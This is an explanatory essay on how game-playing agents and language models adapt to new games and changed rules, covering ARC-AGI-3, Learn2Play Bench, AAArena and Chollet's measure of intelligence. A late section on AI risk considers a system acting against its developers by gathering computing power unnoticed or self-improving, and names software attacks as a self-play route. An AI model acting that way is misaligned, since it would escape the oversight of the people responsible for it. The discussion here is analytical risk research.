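The training tasks have to vary enough that memorising answers doesn't work. AdA's training drew on 25 billion of more than 10^40 possible tasks, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Most random tasks were too easy or too hard for AdA to learn from, so the software kept selecting those at the edge of the agent's ability. Agents trained on a pool of only 200 million tasks did worse on new ones. Memory also mattered, because recurrent networks that could not look back at individual past moments failed to adapt.

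The team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks. Extra trials improved its score on over 80% of them, and it kept improving up to 13 trials, although it never had more than six in training. Thirteen trials take less than nine minutes. Training took 100 billion steps, or about 420 years of play if each step is one of AdA's 7.5 observations per second.

The team also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved with practice, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs, especially over the first few trials. The people reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is better evidence of how fast AdA learned than of how well it played. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. One of these requires using one object as a tool to move another, which AdA had very rarely needed to do in training. Like KataGo on very large boards, AdA had trouble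 with tasks unlike most of its training.

### Games without instructions

As of 2026, the most capable systems that learn new games this way are large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text and for many purposes besides games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs public AI tests and competitions, built 135 small video games to measure how well such models handle something new, and describes them in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

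The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. An easy first level introduces the game, and later levels combine several ideas. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried not to make the games similar to existing ones.

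Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions the player uses, including those spent on finding out how the game works. If a fairly typical successful person needs *h* actions for a level and the model needs *a*, then

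level score = (*h* / *a*)²

with a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 scores 25%, and the test stops a model that uses more than five times the human number. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A player who completed only the first of five levels in every game, as efficiently as a person, would have scored 6.7%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under similarly minimal conditions and 99.9% when it could keep more of its earlier work, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

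### How much the model can remember

A language model needs a program, called a harness, to turn each screen into text and carry out the move in the model's reply. The harness also controls which earlier information the model can read when it chooses its next move, and therefore what it can learn from.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examines why its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol was doing so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, or about 40 screens of 4,096 cells each. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a conversation when it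 gets too long, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The engineers estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on these games, which are easier than the private ones.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness passes on only the notes the model writes, and is the same for every company's models. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

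Comparisons between models need to use the same harness. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. A widely repeated comparison instead used Astra's 99.9% from a different harness, even though Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

Both of Astra's results are relevant to whether a network can learn a game without retraining. The Provider Adapter adds no information about the games, and OpenAI uses the same features in its ordinary products. Astra's weights were the same in both tests, so the 37-point gap between its best scores suggests that learning without retraining depends heavily on memory.

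Some of what Astra learned is readable in its notes. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which steps to take next. One plan began "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 stood for the colours of two mechanisms. A person could find and correct a mistaken rule in such notes, but not in OpenAI Five's weights.

### Hidden rules and new surroundings

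An agent can score well in an unfamiliar game by guessing the rules from general knowledge instead of learning them through play. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made such guesses less useful by writing 20 text games whose hidden rules are new or contradict common sense. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, while hard work achieves nothing. The agent is given the goal and the available actions, and plays each game five times, or ten times for the five hardest.

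Models were also tested without any memory of earlier games. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 improved by only 0.3 points from its early games to its late ones without a memory, but by 16.9 points with a full record of earlier games. Claude Opus 5 got 5.1 points worse without a memory and 11.4 points better with one. The weights were the same either way, so the improvement must have come from the record.

The table gives some of the results on a common scale. OpenCode and Claude Code are both harnesses originally made for programming.

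| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain per game played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 with OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra with OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 with OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 5.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.59 |
| GPT-5 Mini with OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 1.83 |
| Best human player of each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.33 |
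| Best five human players of each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.62 |

The best people scored higher than any model, but the comparison favours people. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and the top human result is the highest score any of them achieved in that game, whereas the models' results are averages of three runs. The strongest models beat the average of the best five students. People varied their actions more than the models did. After a disappointing game, the three best students set a new personal record in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the models.

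In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change from one game to the next while the underlying rule stays the same. Li and colleagues compared how fast agents improved in these games and in games where nothing changed. Six of the seven models they tested with OpenCode improved more slowly when these features changed. On average, their gain per game fell by about a third, from about 4.2 points to 2.8.

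Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 4.90 points per game to 2.23, while Claude Opus 5 fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. In a game about pleasing one's boss, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences again. Some agents remembered only the menu position of a choice that had worked, and picked that position again after the menu changed. The Atari agents' shortcuts failed for much the same reason.

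An agent can also draw the wrong lesson from its experience. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one method condensed Opus 5's experience into written rules. After a single failed combination, it added a rule against many combinations the agent had never tried, including one that would have worked. OpenAI Five sometimes gave up on a new action just as hastily. An agent that keeps the full record can return to the evidence, and for Kimi K3, keeping the full record worked better than any method that condensed it. But for Opus 5, the method that wrote the mistaken rule achieved the highest average score of the six ways of handling memory.

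These tests keep the rule and change the surroundings, whereas a patch often does the opposite.

### Adapting by rewriting a program

A model that learns by keeping notes has to reread them whenever it plays. It can instead store what it has learned in a program that plays the game on its own, as Codex did in work by Zhang and colleagues. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to a model's weights from changes to the prompts, memory, tools and code around it, and describes the second kind as usually faster and easier to undo.

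In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with AAArena, a benchmark that uses 12 games from an annual programming contest at Tsinghua University and 1,920 programs that people wrote for them. An AI agent reads the rules, writes a program and enters it in matches. It then studies replays and revises the code, while its model's weights stay fixed. The agent can request 128 matches against opponents of its choice and 16 evaluations against all the human programs for that game.

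In Dorado, two players recruit heroes, mine gold and try to destroy each other's base. The model GLM-5.3 began with a program that ranked 41st among more than 300. Sending several heroes to one mine is wasteful because only the best miner's rate counts, so the model added a penalty for this. It raised the penalty from 600 to 2,000 and then to 5,000, and the program reached 18th place. Tracking when the mines were open took it to 14th, concentrating upgrades on two heroes to 3rd, and a more careful rule for counterattacks to 2nd. Some other revisions sent it back below 40th place, and the model then restored its best version.

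The table shows the best rank that any of seven AI agents reached in each game. Each result is the median of repeated runs.

| Game | Separate rules | Human programs | Best AI rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 219 | 44 | 1 |
| SnakeGo | 308 | 141 | 1 |
| Rollman | 312 | 64 | 1 |
| MoneCraft | 347 | 112 | 1 |
| AntWar | 368 | 114 | 5 |
| LostSpace | 426 | 111 | 1 |
| AquaWar | 439 | 170 | 1 |
| Generals | 461 | 197 | 10 |
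| Miracle | 581 | 253 | 6 |
| Dorado | 616 | 323 | 2 |
| LOTA | 684 | 200 | 15 |
| AntWar2 | 1,008 | 191 | 5 |

Agents reached first place in six games, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in all six. In some of them, its program was well ahead of the human programs. Its Pacman program had an Elo rating of 2,704, while 2,236 was enough for another agent's program to rank first. The best human program was therefore rated at least 468 points below Opus 5.5's. On the usual Elo scale, a 468-point gap means the stronger program would score about 94% against the weaker one. Runs stopped when a program reached first place, so the agents might have improved further.

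The agents did less well in games with more rules, but a game with few rules isn't necessarily easy to play well. By the same count, chess has 238 rules and Go has 125. GLM-5.3 stopped improving for long stretches in Generals, Miracle and LOTA, although it had matches left.

AAArena's agents needed very little experience compared with self-play. Even in Dorado, which has the most opponents, 16 full evaluations and 128 chosen matches amount to about 5,300 pairings of programs, whereas AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess. The comparison is loose, because AlphaZero started without any knowledge of strategy and became far stronger than a student's program.

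### How this compares with Dota 2 and chess

Astra and the other language models had so much prior training that it is hard to know how new a game is to them. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from an earlier version of the test, which showed models grids of numbers. Google's Gemini 3 correctly named the colours that the numbers stood for, although the prompt had not mentioned colours, so it had probably trained on similar puzzles. A developer could also generate many games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and train on them. ARC Prize does not say whether Astra's training included any.

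As with a patch, it seems fair to count only the extra cost of learning the new game, because the model exists anyway. That cost is still high. Astra's 62.7% result cost $26,098 for 55 games, about $475 per game, and its 99.9% result cost about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

The ARC-AGI-3 games are also short, with half of the human attempts lasting less than 7.4 minutes, and they do not advance until the player acts. OpenAI Five had to choose about seven actions a second against its opponents. A language model that reasons before every move could not keep up with that pace. It could instead write a program to play for it, as in AAArena. But even Opus 5.5's program ranked only 15th in LOTA, where players control heroes and fight along lanes, somewhat as in Dota 2.

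There is little evidence about how strong the play becomes. On the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, but those people were playing each game for the first time. A harder standard would be the foundation's estimate of the fewest actions needed by a player who already understood each game. AAArena's opponents were the best programs from a university contest, not world champions, and they did not adapt to the AI agents' programs.

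OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. This may be the closest of these results to handling a patch, since the model could have learned about the original Slay the Spire from its training data, and the sequel may have been like a large update to a familiar game. But this was one success at a single-player game, with no measure of how well the model usually plays.

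None of these studies lets an agent master a game and then changes the rules. AAArena would be a good place to test this because it has working games and rated opponents. If a new version of Dorado let the mining rates of several heroes add up, the penalty of 5,000 would become a mistake. The agent could correct it by changing one line, but it would first have to notice the new rule and work out which parts of its strategy depended on the old one. The number of matches it needed to regain its rank could be compared with OpenAI Five's eight days on version 7.21.

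## What the cost of adaptation is taken to show

Before OpenAI Five existed, researchers were already arguing about what a network's need for practice shows about its competence. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) used the example of Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting ice floes. Players can collect fish for extra points, and they die if they fall into the water or meet a bear.

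Lake and colleagues argue that someone who knows the game can take up a new goal with "little or no retraining", while a network needs a lot. Their examples include getting the lowest possible score, coming as close as possible to 1,000 points without going over, beating a friend but only just, and touching every floe exactly once. These goals change what counts as success, as Misère Hex does, but not how the floes move.

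### Models and prior experience

Lake and colleagues attribute the difference to what each learner acquires. A person forms a causal model of the game and can use it to plan towards any goal. DQN, the network they discuss, estimates directly from the screen image how many points each action will bring, and those estimates serve only one goal. They predicted that changing the goal or the objects' colours would ruin DQN's play unless someone retrained it. Later tests on altered Atari games confirmed this in many cases but not all.

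A correct model isn't enough by itself, however. The old Hex network lost at Misère Hex even though its simulator applied the right rules.

DQN also needed far more practice than people did. It trained on about 924 hours of Frostbite and scored less than 10% as much as a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Later versions of DQN came close to the gamer's score, but one of them was still below 3.5% of it after two hours of play. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on video, practised for 15 to 20 minutes, and scored 7,810 and 6,710 points, compared with the gamer's average of 4,335. This informal test compared single sessions with an average over 30, but DQN would be unlikely to come close to those scores after 20 minutes of practice.

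The best objection came from a reviewer of the paper, who thought that people and DQN were doing different tasks. A person comes to Frostbite after years of dealing with objects, animals and other games, while DQN starts with none of that experience. DQN's 924 hours of play equal about 58 days at 16 waking hours a day, whereas a 20-year-old has been awake for roughly 117,000 hours. Lake and colleagues agree that people never start from scratch, and argue that this is "the secret to their success".

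Counting only the practice since a patch is fair, but a comparison of who learns more from a given amount of experience has to include the 20 years before the patch as well.

Researchers also differ on where a machine's prior knowledge should come from. Lake and colleagues want machines to have an early grasp of physics and of other people's aims, whether engineers build it in or the machine learns it. DeepMind's response, *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, 2017), agrees that models are essential but prefers agents to learn their own, with less configuration by engineers, though it allows for some built-in knowledge. The recent success of language models at unfamiliar games is consistent with both positions. Their developers relied more on very broad training than on hand-written theories of objects or goals, which favours DeepMind's view. But the models'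 quick learning seems to depend on a great deal of prior knowledge, as Lake and colleagues said it would.

### Buying skill with data

Chollet makes a more general argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that are useful for much else. The same inference fails for a program, because its developers can produce the skill without those abilities by writing in enough knowledge or supplying enough data.

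Chollet illustrates this with a program that stores situations in a table, each paired with a good action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies its action. A video game can supply unlimited data, so developers could fill the table densely enough for the program to play well. But the program would hardly be able to generalise, and more data would not change that. Chollet considers deep-learning systems such as OpenAI Five similar in kind.

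The comparison can't be literally true of OpenAI Five. The agent acted about 7.5 times a second, so the 45,000 years of play that Chollet cites come to about 10^13 actions. A hundred yes-or-no facts can combine in about 10^30 ways, and the agent observed some 16,000 numbers. Its training covered a tiny fraction of the possible situations, so the network must have applied what it learned in some situations to others.

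Chollet would call this local generalisation, the ability to handle new cases of a familiar kind. He distinguishes it from broad generalisation, which includes situations that neither the system nor its developers foresaw. A Dota 2 patch seems to fall between the two. OpenAI's engineers did not know what Valve would change, yet the old policy played each new version well enough to keep learning.

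He also calls OpenAI Five "very brittle", because players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days of its release to the public. Berner and colleagues report that during that event, held from 18 to 21 April 2019, the agent played 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of 7,257 games. Excluding the 3,140 wins in which people abandoned the game, it still won 99%. Its 42 losses were to 29 different teams.

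Both accounts can be right. Very few teams found a weakness, but once a team had found one, a network that wasn't being retrained could not fix it. Chollet's other complaint, that the agent played only a small part of Dota 2, is fair, although he reports 16 heroes and OpenAI reports 17.

### Chollet's definition, applied to a patch

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how much the tasks required it to generalise. As a formula, with simplified symbols, this is

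*I* = average over tasks of [ *w* · *θ* · Σ prob(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

Here *θ* is the skill level counted as sufficient, and *w* is the value placed on reaching it. The sum runs over every course of training *C* that gets the learner to that level. *GD* stands for generalisation difficulty, *P* for prior knowledge and *E* for experience.

Chollet measures these last three by the length of computer programs. Let *S* be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and *H*(*S*) its length in bits. *H*(*S* | *X*) is the number of bits still needed to produce *S* for someone who already has *X*. If *L*₀ is the learner before training and *Lₜ* the learner at step *t*, then

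*P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *L*₀)] / *H*(*S*)

*E* = Σₜ [*H*(*S* | *Lₜ*) − *H*(*S* | *Lₜ*, dataₜ)] / *H*(*S*)

*GD* = *H*(*S* | *R*, *L*₀) / *H*(*S*)

*R* is the shortest program that performs perfectly in the training situations. If *R* also does well enough in the test, *GD* is zero.

Chollet treats the training algorithm as the learner and a finished network as its product. After a patch, the learner is the algorithm plus the old network it starts from. Suppose the shortest adequate program for the new version of a game is 100 bits long (a real one would be far longer), and the old network supplies 90 of those bits. Let *GD* be 0.05, let *w* and *θ* be 1, and assume there is only one possible course of training. The table compares three learners.

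| Learner | *P* | *E* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from the old network and takes in the 10 missing bits in one step | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Starts from the old network and takes in the 10 missing bits over 1,000 steps | 0.90 | 50.05 | 0.001 |
| Starts from nothing and takes in all 100 bits in one step | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The slow learner does badly because *E* counts the information available in the data at each step, whether or not the learner absorbs it. If all the bits the learner still lacks are available at every step, and it absorbs only 0.01 of a bit each time, the available bits add up to 5,005.

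Under this definition, the learner with the old network scores no higher than the one that starts from scratch, because old knowledge counts against a learner exactly as new experience does. Surgery may have saved OpenAI months, but that saving does not raise the score. An agent whose training games prepare it completely for the test scores zero, however well it plays. Self-play on the final version of a game comes fairly close to such complete preparation, except that human opponents play differently from copies of the agent.

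Nobody can calculate *H* exactly for real programs. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge. He doesn't claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one, and he accepts that performance on a single task is the right measure when that task is all anyone wants from the system.

The best reply to his argument rests on that concession. His formula counts information, and he lists time, computation and energy as other kinds of efficiency someone might care about. A company that needs a strong agent after a patch cares about time and money, as does anyone who has to face that agent. A low score means that the training process learned inefficiently, but an inefficient process can still produce a network that beats the world champions.

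### Retraining as a kind of flexibility

Chollet's distinction between a learner and its product can also be used to defend systems like AlphaZero. Each AlphaZero network plays one game, but the same training process produced them all, so on this view the flexibility is in the training process rather than the network. A developer with a simulator and enough computing power can train a competent agent for whatever rules currently apply.

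The argument is stronger because a trained network can be copied. Suppose a million Dota 2 players each need ten hours to get used to a patch, or about 1,100 years in total. At its average pace, OpenAI Five played about 2,000 years' worth of games in the eight days between its last upgrade and the match against OG, which would be very inefficient for a single player. But OpenAI had to do this only once and could then run the retrained network on as many machines as it could pay for, whereas each person has to spend their own ten hours adapting.

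Some of this flexibility belongs to people, because OpenAI's engineers did part of the adapting by hand. Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalisation" for a system's ability to handle situations that are new to both the system and its developers. By that standard, the flexible system is the laboratory, including its staff and machines, and OpenAI Five is one part of it.

The argument also applies only to environments in which a developer can train an agent. Berner and colleagues, who had tested their methods on one game, hypothesise that these methods can solve any continuous environment with two opposing teams, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as long as hundreds of thousands of copies of it can run in parallel.

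Outside games, the condition most often missing is a readily available simulator. OpenAI could use Valve's own game as its simulator, but after the Balatro patches somebody had to write a new simulator. Nobody has a simulator of a company or an election that is accurate enough for an agent to practise in.

The hypothesis also depends on a clear score, which a contest between two teams provides. Some of the Frostbite goals that Lake and colleagues list would be easy to score. For example, a programmer could write a few lines of code to reward the agent for touching each floe once, then retrain it. Another goal on their list, teaching a friend to play as efficiently as possible, is much harder to score because the result depends on the friend. Even in Dota 2, the agent needed rewards for more than winning. OpenAI's team used its own knowledge of the game to choose rewards for gold and other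 intermediate goals, and these were important for successful training.

### How often the agent would be up to date

Retraining also has to finish before the rules change again. Suppose that it takes *T* days, that changes arrive every *D* days, and that the agent is of no use until retraining is complete. It is then up to date for

1 − *T*/*D*

of the time, or never if *T* is as long as *D* or longer.

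According to the dates that Berner and colleagues give, OpenAI moved to a new version of Dota 2 three times, at intervals of 125 and 106 days. OpenAI made its own changes to the game or the training about every 14 days. The table applies the formula to three training times as an illustration and does not record what any agent did.

| Training time | Changes 125 days apart | Changes 106 days apart | Changes 14 days apart |
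|---|---|---|---|
| 55 days (Rerun) | 56% | 48% | never |
| 8 days (OpenAI Five, from its last upgrade to the OG match) | 94% | 92% | 43% |
| 9 hours (AlphaZero learning chess) | over 99% | over 99% | 97% |

An agent that had to be trained from scratch, as Rerun was, would have been ready for about half the time between Valve's versions. If the game changed every 14 days, the agent would be three versions behind when it finished training. DeepMind's hardware can train an AlphaZero network from scratch so quickly that changes to chess at the same rate would hardly matter.

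The formula overstates the harm of a change for an agent that keeps its old network, because such an agent plays tolerably from the first day, and for a publisher, which can start retraining before it releases a patch. The formula fits best when changes come without warning and make the old skill nearly worthless. Few game patches are like that, but an opponent trying to defeat the agent might well choose such changes.

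### Whether dangerous competence needs quick adaptation

Writers on AI risk distinguish two ways of producing a capable system. In task-based training, developers optimise the system separately for each task, as they did with AlphaZero and OpenAI Five. In generalisation-based training, the system learns broad skills from tasks with plenty of data, then applies them to new tasks with little or no further training, as language models do. The distinction is not sharp. AlphaZero, for example, trained only against itself but generalised to beating Stockfish, which plays quite differently.

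One argument that the most dangerous abilities require generalisation starts from jobs like running a company. A chief executive's decisions depend on the industry, the competitors, the government and the character of the staff, which all keep changing. Nobody can simulate that range of conditions, and there are too few chief executives to learn from, because reinforcement learning can need billions of steps even for much simpler tasks. A system able to outmanoeuvre companies or governments would face the same variety, and people would change their behaviour to stop it. If it needed 55 days of retraining after each countermeasure, they could probably stay ahead of it.

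On this reasoning, the amount of retraining that game-playing agents need is mildly reassuring. It suggests that superhuman skill at Dota 2 is far from the kind of competence that would let a system act successfully against resistance in the wider world.

One reply draws on Eric Drexler, who has argued that task-based training will scale up to superhuman performance on a range of complex tasks. If so, a collection of specialised systems, each retrained when necessary, might do most of what a general one could. The variety of a chief executive's work suggests that this isn't a complete account. Another reply is that a system doesn't need every ability to cause harm. It may be enough to be very good at one task that happens to meet the conditions for self-play. Attacking software is a plausible candidate, since a developer can run copies of a program in a test environment and check automatically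 whether an attack worked.

Another reply is that broad training can take place before a system faces a new task. As adults, people use abilities they gained through evolution and childhood on quite different tasks, such as modern office work. A language model likewise does most of its learning before it is given a particular problem. An enormous amount of training is therefore not evidence that the finished system will adapt slowly. GPT-6 Astra learned most of the ARC-AGI-3 games with its weights fixed, so training that needs a lot of data does not always produce an inflexible system, though it did for DQN and OpenAI Five.

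Whether the need for retraining limits the danger from AI depends on who would do the retraining. A government or company that uses AI against others already has engineers and machines, so the inflexibility of a single network protects people only until it has been retrained. But a system acting against its developers' wishes would have to adapt without retraining, or get hold of a great deal of computing power and use it unnoticed. Even a system that could design better versions of itself would probably have to train them, and the available computing power might limit how fast it could improve.

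### The dispute about continual learning

Since 2025 much of this argument has been about continual learning, a model's ability to keep improving from experience after release, as an employee does over months in a job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a huge bottleneck in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help produce his show, and concluded that it is hard to get ordinary humanlike work out of the models because they lack some fundamental abilities.

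Patel made the point more sharply in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he observed that AI companies were paying for training environments in which models practise using a web browser or Excel. He argued that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AI that matches people in every area is not imminent. A person doesn't need to rehearse every piece of software in advance. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast. He expected it to arrive gradually, so the first company to make progress on it would not gain a runaway lead.

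His dilemma overlooks that practice on many particular tasks can produce a general ability to learn new ones, as AdA's training did. In that case, the rehearsals are neither pointless nor a sign of failure. They may also be worth doing until there is a better method.

Others share his doubts. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this very fundamental. A forum post, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, claims that language models have made no progress at all on six problems, including continual learning, data efficiency and generalisation. That claim is too strong given the evidence from games. In Learn2Play Bench, for instance, models with a record of earlier games did improve, although playing a game five or ten times shows little about how they would learn over months in a job.

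The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was less sceptical than Patel about many of these considerations. Patel's 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, included a section on whether continual learning is necessary. Amodei still expected what he calls "geniuses in a data center" within a few years and possibly that same year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026). In another interview that February, he doubted that continual learning was necessary but added that nobody knew yet.

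Most of these statements are about when AI will match human workers, not when it could do serious harm. A system might be able to do a great deal of damage quickly even if it can't learn a job over six months.

Amodei also raised the possibility of making AI systems safe by preventing them from learning continually, perhaps under an international treaty, although he doubted this would work. A developer could then test a network before releasing it and know that its weights would stay the same. But a model can also learn from its own records, as GPT-6 Astra did, so a treaty would have to limit both changes to a system's weights and what it may remember.
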